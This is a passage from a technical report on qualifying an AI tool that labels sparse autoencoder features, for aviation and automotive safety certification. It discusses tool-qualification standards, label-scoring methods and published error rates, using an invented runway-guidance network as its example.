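The report's usage level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, such as an offline support tool. Level B1 applies if the function they are developing can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. The steering system and the robot's stopping system both make automated decisions, so the labeller would be at B1 on a plain reading. The distinction has no practical effect here, because the report's classification table has the same entries for both levels.

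The technology class matters more. Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II is for AI that those standards only partly cover, but for which engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. Class III is for AI with no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. The report treats software libraries as Class I and deep learning models as more likely to be Class II or III.

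Because the labeller's explainer is a deep learning model, the labeller is in Class II if the company can state what a good label must be and find adequate ways to test for it, and in Class III otherwise. For Class II, the company can work out a suitable set of requirements from existing principles of risk reduction. The report gives no method for Class III.

An annex to the report reviews the techniques in IEC 61508, including two for tools. It describes certified tools as hard to obtain because AI developers usually work with off-the-shelf software. It contrasts TensorFlow, a program for building and training networks, with TensorRT, a certified program that converts a trained network into a form the product can run. The annex accepts confidence from use as a measure to consider. However, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this annex applies to Class I elements, so it gives little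 support for relying on a language model's past use.

ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for engineers to use with the existing functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI that engineers use "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which would include a labeller whose output supports verification. The British standards body, BSI, describes the same scope for part 3, a collection of examples.

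ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop, lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools as part of the draft. ELISA is a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The appendix could give companies the criteria that TR 5469 lacks, but it may still change. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, and committee drafts can change considerably before publication.

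Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024 on AI in road vehicles. ISO's summary of the final draft lists "tools used to support AI" among the subjects covered. The summary of the published version, in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), adds that the specification "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods". Both statements apply to a labeller, because it supports the development of a network and uses a second network to do so.

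The carmaker would therefore go back to clause 11 of ISO 26262 for the labeller. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page from a company that sells tool qualification, confirms that clause 11's principles apply to AI development tools. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February for a new version in at least two parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

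### EASA and ED-324

EASA (2026) stated a general rule for AI-based tools in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified "to a level commensurate with the associated risk".

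The first part of this rule matches DO-178C. The second could lead to a different tool qualification level, because criterion 3 assigns TQL-5 to a trace at every software level. An authority that wanted more than TQL-5 for a Level A trace could cite EASA's wording. But the paper contributes to an international discussion and does not change the existing rules.

EASA's more detailed guidance is in its concept papers on AI. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the first two issues of that guidance treat the programs and computers used for training. Under objective LM-03, the applicant must identify this training environment and must qualify it if claiming certification credit for it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished network. The objective does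 not mention labelling, but the same reasoning would lead an applicant to claim as little credit as possible for labels.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. ELISA's slides list it among the documents to consult on AI-based tools. EASA still described it as a proposal in September.

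ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, covers machine learning in aircraft or air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an overview of the seventh draft, does not discuss tools that use AI, so an applicant would probably still qualify the labeller under DO-330. The committee missed its planned publication date of June 2026, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

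The first issue of ED-324 will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar limit at EASA, which will not initially accept machine learning at Levels A or B, so the Level A runway system is outside both. At Level C, even a tool whose labels justify dropping tests needs only TQL-5, so the first real applicants may avoid the extra objectives of TQL-4.

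### Whether a human has to stay in the loop

At the ELISA workshop in London, Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded computers, questioned whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) lists uses for such a tool, including working out what existing code is meant to do and writing requirements for it. A labeller does something similar for features.

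Charrier answers, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop." His first reason is that the results are probabilistic, which fits poorly with a qualification process built around predictable tools. He also questions how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain its decisions. The slides are marked as work in progress and record one engineer's position, with no sign that the workshop adopted it.

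Some of these are not obstacles under the present rules. An applicant at TQL-5 does not have to show how the developer built the tool, and a carmaker can validate a tool under ISO 26262 without explaining each output. The question about false positives and false negatives is more serious, because an applicant that cannot estimate how often labels are wrong will struggle to show that the labeller is good enough for the trace.

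EASA's conference paper comes closest to a contrary view. It assumes that organisations can qualify AI-based tools and does not make this conditional on a new standard. The planned appendix to TS 22440 rests on the same assumption. Neither document shows that a language model would qualify, and EASA does not explain how an applicant should deal with the problems Charrier raises.

Thomas and Wagner (2026) find in *Culture Clashes* that language models can be very useful in engineering safety-critical systems but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much. They classify uses by how independently the model acts, how much its output affects and how easily people can observe what it has produced.

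Human review removes the need to qualify the tool only if the reviewer does the whole check. An engineer who only reads the label "painted centreline stripes" and clicks "approve" has not verified it.

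## How a language model labels a feature, and what a correct label would be

An engineer can verify a label only if they know what would make it correct. Researchers broadly agree on how to write labels automatically, but they disagree about what a correct label is. They usually collect inputs that activate the feature, have the explainer describe what those inputs have in common, and score the description on inputs the explainer has not seen. Most published work applies this procedure to language models, where the inputs are passages of text. The runway labeller would apply it to pictures.

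### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran language models on ten million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it and listed the strength of each activation. They then gave the excerpts to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and instructed it to describe the common pattern concisely. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

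The choice of inputs limits the label before the explainer writes anything. In one sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. That share fell to 1% on text closer to the network's training data.

The label also depends on which activating inputs the explainer sees. For one feature, the strongest examples led the explainer to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When Paulo and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the new label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and its accuracy on one test rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample replaced a clear label about food and leftovers with a vague one about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

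The label for feature 2,071 of the runway network could be wrong in the first of these ways if the pictures that activate the feature most strongly all show painted stripes. A sample from the whole range of activations could include the cracks too, provided the dataset includes repaired runways.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same outline with a newer model. It sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with an extra bin for documents that do not activate it. The explainer then writes at most 20 words about excerpts from across the bins. For images, small patches can take the place of tokens, as in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses a network that classifies photographs of aircraft.

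### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 for single neurons. The scorer reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will be active at each token or patch. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted ones *s*:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the feature, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. In this invented example, the scorer has the label "painted centreline stripes" and six patches from runway pictures.

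| Patch | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh stripe | 9 | 9 |
| Worn stripe | 7 | 9 |
| Sealed crack | 8 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |
| Hangar roof | 0 | 0 |
| Edge light | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 4 and the predictions average 3. The top of the fraction is 72 and the bottom is √(98 × 108), or about 103, so the score is 0.70. Without the sealed crack, the same label scores 0.99, so the score depends heavily on whether the test includes one.

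In detection, the scorer only has to decide whether an input activates the feature anywhere. Suppose the test uses 200 small sections cut from runway pictures, of which 100 activate feature 2,071. Of those 100, 80 show a stripe and 20 show only a sealed crack. The scorer answers yes to the 80 and no to the 20. Of the 100 sections that do not activate the feature, it correctly rejects 90 and wrongly accepts 10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

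balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating inputs accepted + share of other inputs rejected) = ½ × (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when most inputs do not activate the feature. If the feature were active in one section out of 100, a scorer that always answered no would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues score most of their labels on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts, so the two measures are equal for those labels.

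Balanced accuracy can make a label for a rare feature look better than it is. Of 10,000 random sections, 100 would activate the feature and 9,900 would not. At the rates above, the scorer would accept 80 of the 100 and 990 of the 9,900, so fewer than one in twelve of the accepted sections would activate the feature.

Fuzzing is a finer test than detection because the scorer sees an input with certain tokens or patches marked and decides whether the marked parts fit the label. Suppose that in 15 of the 80 sections with a stripe, the feature is responding to a sealed crack beside it. Detection counts those 15 as successes because a stripe is in view. In fuzzing, the mark falls on the crack and the scorer rejects it. If the scorer accepts the marks in the other 65 sections and rejects 95 of 100 marks placed on patches that do not activate the feature, the fuzzing score is ½ × (0.65 + 0.95) =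 0.80.

Detection can also expose a label that passes fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose label described formal or descriptive verbs that "link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the marked verbs. But such verbs are very common, and the label was too vague about which passages they activate the feature in, so it scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing.

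Simulation costs at least five times as much as either of the other methods. Researchers have usually run it only on inputs that activate the feature, so it reveals little about whether a label is too broad. Human ratings of labels correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for each label because the methods fail in different ways.

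### What DO-330 would require of a correct label

An applicant can't simply require "correct labels" and report a fuzzing score. From TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 expects operational requirements to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. The text on reviewing them omits "verifiable", but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4* (2020) confirms that an applicant should check for it. This objective does not apply at TQL-5, but the applicant must still test the tool against its requirements, which is impossible if they are unverifiable.

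The applicant must also validate the requirements against the credit claimed, and the tool against the project's needs, which Pothon says include unwritten ones. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) adds that the requirements must cover the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The Forum's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) explains that for an off-the-shelf tool, the applicant also describes a set of representative use cases. For the runway labeller, these would include features with more than one cause, and pictures of runways at night, in rain and with repaired surfaces.

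The requirement "Each label shall have a fuzzing score of at least 0.8" is verifiable but should fail validation, because a label can meet it and still omit something the feature responds to. The labeller replaces an engineer who finds out what a feature responds to and decides whether a requirement accounts for it. In the example above, feature 2,071's label scores exactly 0.80 but leaves out sealed cracks, which the engineer would have been expected to find.

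### Four properties a label might need

A correct label needs coverage, meaning that everything that activates the feature fits the label. It also needs exclusion, meaning that inputs that do not activate the feature do not fit the label. "Painted centreline stripes" fails on coverage because the sealed cracks also activate the feature. An engineer could replace it with "long thin lines on the runway", which fits both the stripes and the cracks. But if the lines along the runway's edges do not activate the feature, the new label fails on exclusion.

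Paulo and colleagues observed this trade-off in their own labels. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature but missed more of the weaker activations, while labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths could become too broad.

A label can satisfy both properties and still be wrong about what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the language model write more about war. The feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which fits both facts. But someone who read only the label "business competition" would not expect this effect, while the label "war" would lead them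 to look for the feature in the wrong texts. A third property of a correct label is therefore that it predicts how changing the feature affects the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to write output-centred labels. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. The second sets the feature to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most. They compared labels from the first method with ordinary input-based labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described complementary aspects of the feature, and in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. In the remaining 13% the labels had no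 clear relation.

The runway network needs a different kind of effect label because its output is a distance and an angle. To find the effect of feature 2,071, an engineer can remove it from the layer's activations:

x′ = x − f₂₀₇₁d₂₀₇₁

The engineer then runs the rest of the network on x′ and compares the two estimates. The engineer can't predict the result from the label "painted centreline stripes". Durand and colleagues describe a runway detector that outputs the positions of the runway's four corners, with an uncertainty for each. In a detector like this, removing a feature might change only the uncertainties. A label that covered only positions would omit this effect.

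The fourth property is that the label holds across the whole operating domain, meaning all the conditions in which the aircraft may use the network. Researchers often call a feature "dead" if it never activates on their dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts to activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the features taken from the activations that pass between layers, and 9% of those taken from one type of layer's own output. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token. Similarly, a runway feature that never activates on dry concrete might activate on a wet surface at night, in which case "never active" would be true only of the dataset.

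How much each property matters depends on the certification credit the applicant seeks. An applicant who uses the labels to justify dropping tests on repaired runways relies on coverage and the operating domain, because the danger is a cause the label doesn't name, such as tar. If the applicant uses the labels to choose which features to remove from the network, the effect on the output matters most. Tracing a feature to the requirement about painted stripes also requires exclusion, because a feature that responds only to fresh paint doesn't account for the network's behaviour on worn paint.

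### Where researchers' definitions differ

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sort methods of evaluating labels into five families: predicting activations, testing inputs, testing effects on outputs, comparing the label's meaning with other text, and asking people. They warn that the simulation score, the most widely used measure, can be hard to interpret because a high score may reflect the scorer's own skill at finding patterns.

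*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures. It treats the feature as a detector for the concept in the label and tests how well the feature detects that concept.

For *clarity*, a language model writes new inputs that fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random inputs do. For *responsiveness*, a language model rates existing inputs as clearly showing the concept, partly showing it or not showing it. The researchers discard the middle group and compare the activations of the other two. Both scores use the same formula, in which *p* is the share of pairs where the input with the concept has the higher activation:

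score = |2p − 1|

*Purity* uses the same ratings but penalises strong activations on inputs without the concept. The researchers rank the inputs from strongest to weakest activation and calculate the average precision. In a simple ranking, they go down the list and, at each input that shows the concept, calculate the share of inputs so far that show it. The average precision is the mean of these shares.

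In the simulation example, the two stripes have activations of 9 and 7, and the other four patches have 8, 0, 0 and 0. The stripe has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs of a stripe and a non-stripe, so responsiveness is 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75. The stripes rank first and third, with the crack second. Precision is 1/1 at the first stripe and 2/3 at the second, so purity, the average of the two, is 0.83.

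For *faithfulness*, the researchers amplify or reverse the feature by several amounts and measure how often the output then contains the concept. If R₀ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share they achieve by changing it, then:

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

The score is zero if no change raises the share above R₀.

One feature that Puri and colleagues studied responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because new sentences about belts did not activate it. In the terms used above, the label had coverage but not exclusion. Puri and colleagues also looked at the 10% of labels with the best simulation scores in a published set. Their clarity and responsiveness were only slightly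 better than in the whole set, and their purity was worse. An applicant who chose labels by simulation score could end up with more features that also respond to something the label doesn't name.

FADE would need changes before it was used on the runway network. It assumes a concept is rare in the data, but nearly every picture taken from a runway's centreline shows centreline stripes, so random pictures would be a poor comparison. Scoring small patches instead of whole pictures would largely solve this. FADE also discards inputs that partly match the concept, which would remove faded stripes from the test, and those are among the cases an authority would most want to see. Its faithfulness measure has no direct equivalent here because the network outputs an angle, which cannot contain stripes.

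Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, reject the assumption that describing the inputs that activate a feature is enough. They read a feature's role from the weights, without running any text through the model. The autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and adds another when the feature is active. Liu and Deng compare both directions with the model's internal representation of each token. They call the feature semantic if the ten best-matching tokens are closely related and stand out clearly from the rest.

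About 24% of the features in one Gemma 2 model and 26% in a larger one passed the second comparison, averaged over the layers. Those figures depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, and a feature that fails may still have a meaning that no small group of tokens expresses. Some features may also have a different function, such as changing which earlier parts of a text the next layer draws on, and a label about topics would not describe that.

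Liu and Deng tested their readings by setting semantic features to zero. In 88% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the score of the predicted token more than removing a similar, non-semantic feature did. This is stronger evidence about a feature's effects than any of the three common scores, but it does not show that the ten tokens describe everything the feature does.

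Agreement with an existing label does not show that a new label is correct either. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to write labels from a feature's direction alone and measured how often the results agreed with published labels. They acknowledge this limitation, noting that the published labels were themselves inferred from activating examples.

The table sets the four properties against the tests that come closest to measuring them.

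| Property | How a label for feature 2,071 could fail | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It names only stripes, but sealed cracks also activate the feature | Share of activating inputs accepted in detection or fuzzing; purity |
| Exclusion | It names all lines on the runway, but edge lines do not activate the feature | Share of other inputs rejected in detection or fuzzing; clarity |
| Effect on the output | It implies that the feature helps, but on repaired runways removing it improves the estimate | Faithfulness; removing the feature |
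| Operating domain | It fits on dry runways but not on wet ones | Any of the above, if the test inputs include wet runways |

### A sample requirement for the runway labeller

The requirement "The tool shall give each feature its correct label" cannot be verified, because there is no set of correct labels to check against. A requirement can instead describe how a feature must behave if the tool gives it a certain label. The version below is a sketch, and its percentages are illustrative.

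> For each feature, the tool shall output one concept from the approved list, or "unexplained". When it outputs a concept, at least 98% of the test patches that activate the feature shall show that concept, and at least 90% of the test patches that show the concept shall activate the feature. In at least 90% of the test pictures that activate the feature, removing it shall have the effect on heading error that the list gives for that concept. These three requirements shall hold separately for each operating condition in the test plan.

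The applicant would also have to define "activate", perhaps as exceeding 10% of the feature's highest activation, the threshold *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses to highlight words. For painted stripes, the list would include the claim that removing the feature increases the heading error. On a repaired runway, removing feature 2,071 might reduce the error, because the sealed cracks had been shifting the estimate to one side. The engineers could then use item 3 to find the fault even if they did not know why the feature was active.

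An engineer can verify all four items by counting, which requires knowing what each patch shows but not a true label. If the pictures come from a simulator, it can record where it drew the stripes and the tar. For real photographs, people would have to mark the patches. If a language model marked them instead, the applicant would need separate evidence that its marks were right.

The approved list needs precise definitions, because two engineers may disagree about whether a faint outline of old paint is a stripe. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a structured language for labels instead of free prose, which is one way to reduce such disputes. A shorter list would also help. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* distinguishes only two kinds of content, the geometry of the scene and its incidental style. A label with two options is much easier to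 check than one with sixty, but it could not link a feature to a particular requirement about stripes.

Even with good definitions, the requirement doesn't distinguish between labels that fit the test pictures equally well. Suppose the engineers find the sealed cracks and add two concepts to the list, "painted stripes or sealed cracks" and "long narrow marks parallel to the runway". If the pictures contain no other marks of that shape, both labels may pass every item and so count as correct. The labels give different predictions for the black streaks that tyres leave on landing, but the engineers would have to think of tyre marks and add pictures of them to find out which label is better.

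So the requirement is verifiable, but its completeness depends on item 4. If the test plan leaves out repaired runways, the label "painted centreline stripes" passes. No score can reveal this omission, but the applicant can catch it during validation by asking people who maintain and fly from runways what else the cameras might see.

The requirement also has a loophole, because a tool that always answered "unexplained" would satisfy it. The applicant could add that the tool must label at least 90% of the features whose removal noticeably changes the heading estimate. But the tool might then fail because the sparse autoencoder had produced features that nobody could label.

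### When the feature is at fault

A feature may respond to painted stripes, hangar door edges and glare from wet grass, which have nothing in common that a person would recognise. Puri and colleagues would accept a list as a correct label, since their method allows a feature to have several unrelated concepts as long as the description includes them all. Such a list might be accurate but useless as a trace, because no single requirement would explain it. A feature with dozens of weak causes may not even have a usable list. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* warns that its features may have several meanings, depend on context and only partly match aircraft parts.

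A label may therefore score low because the explainer described a coherent feature badly, or because the feature is not coherent. To tell these cases apart, the applicant has to test the features without using labels.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use an intruder test that requires no label. A person or a language model sees four inputs that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, people averaged 65%, and about one feature in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose also question whether every understandable feature can be described in a few words. An engineer might reliably recognise the pictures that activate a feature without finding a phrase for them. The labeller would then fail on a feature that a human reviewer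 could understand.

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model examples that activate a feature, had it write similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. They left labels out because a label-based test cannot distinguish a bad label from a bad feature. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. People who compared a sample of the failed texts with the originals rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", against 83% for real activating examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the generated texts.

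For the runway network, this would mean a feature that responds to some painted stripes and ignores others that look the same. The label "Painted centreline stripes" would fail item 2 of the sample requirement, and rewording it would not help, because nobody could describe which stripes the feature ignores. A larger autoencoder may not help either, since Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as the number of features rose.

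As Pothon's reasoning about combined tools suggests, the applicant still has to qualify the whole chain for the finished trace, but should test the autoencoder and the explainer against separate requirements. The autoencoder's features should first pass checks such as the intruder and sensitivity tests. The applicant can then judge the explainer on features known to be coherent. Some of these can be built for the purpose, such as a simple detector for stripes and tar whose correct label the engineers already know.

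Without that separation, engineers may try to repair a bad feature by rewriting the explainer's prompt. They might end up with a label such as "markings and other details on the runway surface", which is broad enough to fit most of the pictures and seems to belong to a requirement. "Unexplained" would be a better output, because the feature would then go to an engineer.

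## How often automated labels and explanations are wrong

Published error rates for automated labelling vary with the network, the features the researchers sampled and what they counted as an error. They still show which mistakes are common, and some of these would do much more harm in a certification file than others.

### The first measurements

In 2023 Bills and colleagues, who introduced the simulation score, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more. Some of the low scores arose because no short label fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues also lost some precision by putting the activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

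In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) re-examined the labels with the best scores. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on every input that mentions the concept and on no others, so they counted an error whenever the neuron failed to activate on such an input or activated on any other. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the network's behaviour changed as the labels implied. Even these labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect.

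Researchers now mostly label sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, and they use better explainers, so these results are a poor guide to current error rates. The results still show that a label can score well on one test but fail when someone checks it in both directions or looks at the neuron's effects.

### Accuracy per test item is not the share of correct labels

Most later studies report how often a scorer, given only the label, can tell which inputs activate the feature. Guessing would be right half the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' study was between 70% and 80%, depending on the model. This is the percentage of test items the scorer classified correctly, so it does not mean that 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong.

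In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each layer to be active at once, which forces each neuron to specialise. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 of the neurons, then used each label to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron (ten did). It classified 87% of the examples correctly, compared with 61% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

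Very different sets of labels could produce the same 87%.

| Possible set of labels | Accuracy per item | Labels with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Every label fits 87% of its items | 87% | 100% |
| 73% of labels fit every item and 27% are no better than guessing | 87% | About 27% |
| 87% of labels fit every item and 13% fit none | 87% | 13% |

To find the share of wrong labels, researchers must decide how many errors make a label wrong and then check each label's score against that threshold. Scores based on 20 items per label are imprecise. A label that fits 80% of all inputs would score at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five.

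The choice of features can change the result just as much. The labels that Meng and colleagues generated agreed with published ones for 80.5% of 200 features near the start of the autoencoder's list, where training prioritizes features, but for only 56.1% of 1,000 features drawn from the whole list. Both sets had passed the same quality filter. With the same amount of training data, agreement also fell from 48% at layer 16 of the largest model to 25% at layer 53. These figures measure agreement between labels, not error rates, but a vendor that tested only the first few hundred features of one layer could report a much better figure than the applicant would see in use.

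### Labels that are too broad

A label is too broad if it covers things that do not activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma et al., 2025) describes this as a common fault and tests labels on near misses, texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. Random texts are a much easier test because even a vague label excludes most of them. For the label "painted centreline stripes", near misses would include edge lines and taxiway markings.

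Tian and colleagues came across the same fault while designing their sensitivity test. In early trials, they also gave the feature's automated label to the language model that wrote the test texts. Fewer texts then activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

Sometimes a label is too broad because it omits something that all the examples share. Andrylie and colleagues looked for features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, that are active mainly in one language. The labels for two of the English features describe fragments of conversation and the structural elements of formal writing, but don't mention English. If the explainer was given only English examples, nothing in them indicated that the language mattered. Similarly, an explainer given only examples of dry runways would have no reason to put "dry" in a label.

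The feature itself may also have gaps that its examples do not reveal. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive on texts about algebra because a separate algebra feature activates on them instead. Similarly, a feature for painted runway markings might fail to activate on the markings at the touchdown zone.

Tian and colleagues found that 6% of the high-scoring features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B activated on at most half of the similar texts, and just under 2% activated on at most a fifth. If 6% of the 16,384 runway features also activated on at most half of such texts, about 1,000 labels would overstate what their features respond to.

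### Labels that leave out a cause

The opposite error is a label that is too narrow to cover some of the inputs that activate the feature. Andrylie and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. Their scorer used the labels to predict which examples would activate each feature. Its positive predictions were right 85% of the time, but it missed 36% of the examples that activated the feature. Some of those misses may be due to the scorer rather than the labels. But the features should have been fairly easy to label, since each was active in at least 98% of the examples in one language and at most about half as often in any other.

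A label that misses a third of the activating inputs will at least get a poor score. One that misses a rare cause may get an excellent score. If a cause accounts for a share *p* of the activating inputs, the chance that a random test of *n* activating inputs contains no example of it is:

chance of missing the cause = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the patches that activate feature 2,071 show sealed cracks and the rest show painted stripes.

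| Activating patches in the test | Chance that none shows a sealed crack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Korznikov and colleagues used ten activating examples per neuron, and Paulo and colleagues usually used 100. Even if a sealed crack appears in the test, the score barely changes. If sealed cracks make up 1% of the activating patches and the label "painted centreline stripes" correctly classifies every other patch, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.995.

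These chances also assume that the patches are independent. An aircraft's camera takes many nearly identical pictures during one landing, so 300 patches from three landings may contain little more information than three patches. An applicant would therefore have to count runways and conditions as well as patches.

Researchers' sampling choices can make rare causes even harder to find. Korznikov and colleagues favoured examples with strong activations, so a cause that activates a neuron weakly would seldom appear. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and features that often failed to activate when the examples were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed both filters. The filters made their sensitivity figures more trustworthy, but those figures do not cover rare features. A runway feature that responds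 only to an emergency vehicle would probably have been excluded.

Agentic explainers may do better, because they can test a label and revise it. SAGE, for example, proposes several explanations for a feature, designs inputs to distinguish between them and refines the explanations based on the resulting activations. An agent labelling feature 2,071 could add a sealed crack to a picture of bare concrete and see whether the feature activates. However, it may not try this test if all its starting examples show paint.

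### Labels that are wrong about effects

A label can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still mislead an engineer about what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found no clear relation between input and output labels for 13% of features. The true share may be higher, because they compared only labels that had already passed tests.

Other experiments are more encouraging. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language and changed relatively little in others. But strengthening those features hardly affected that language and could affect others, which no one would expect from the labels. Korznikov and colleagues found a neuron related to hunger, and forcing its activation far below zero made "eat" and "ate" much less likely as the next word. However, they had designed the network to be easy to interpret,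 and a runway network would lack that advantage unless its developer trained it the same way.

A feature's effects matter most when the feature looks irrelevant. Suppose feature 9,388 is correctly labelled as responding only to hangar roofs. An engineer might write in the certification file that the feature is harmless because hangars have nothing to do with the centreline. If later layers use the feature to estimate the aircraft's heading, that justification is wrong even though the label is accurate.

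### Which errors would hide a hazard

| Error | Example on the runway | What the certification file would then contain |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Centreline markings" for a feature that ignores worn paint | A trace that overstates what the network can detect |
| Too narrow in common cases | "Painted stripes" for a feature that often responds to edge lights | A false trace, though ordinary tests should expose it |
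| Silent on a rare cause | "Painted stripes" for a feature that sometimes responds to sealed cracks | A false trace that ordinary tests would probably not expose |
| Wrong about effects | "Hangar roofs, harmless" for a feature that shifts the heading estimate | A mistaken reason to ignore or remove the feature |
| "Unexplained" for a feature with a clear meaning | No label for a plain stripe detector | An extra review by an engineer |

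The most dangerous of these for the runway system is a label that omits a rare cause, like the one for feature 2,071, because its high score gives the engineers no reason to investigate. If the labelling and test images come from the same collection, both will have the same gap.

A label that is too broad can also hide a hazard. If the network's only feature for the centreline does not respond to worn paint, the aircraft may lose its guidance on an old runway, even though the feature is traced to the right requirement in the file. Tests on worn runways could reveal this fairly easily, because paint is known to wear off.

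An average error rate doesn't distinguish errors that add review work from errors that hide faults. A labeller that wrongly answers "unexplained" for 5% of features creates about 800 unnecessary reviews. One that omits a hazardous cause from 0.1% of its labels has a far lower error rate but would leave about 16 hidden faults in the file.

### Tools that write free text about activations

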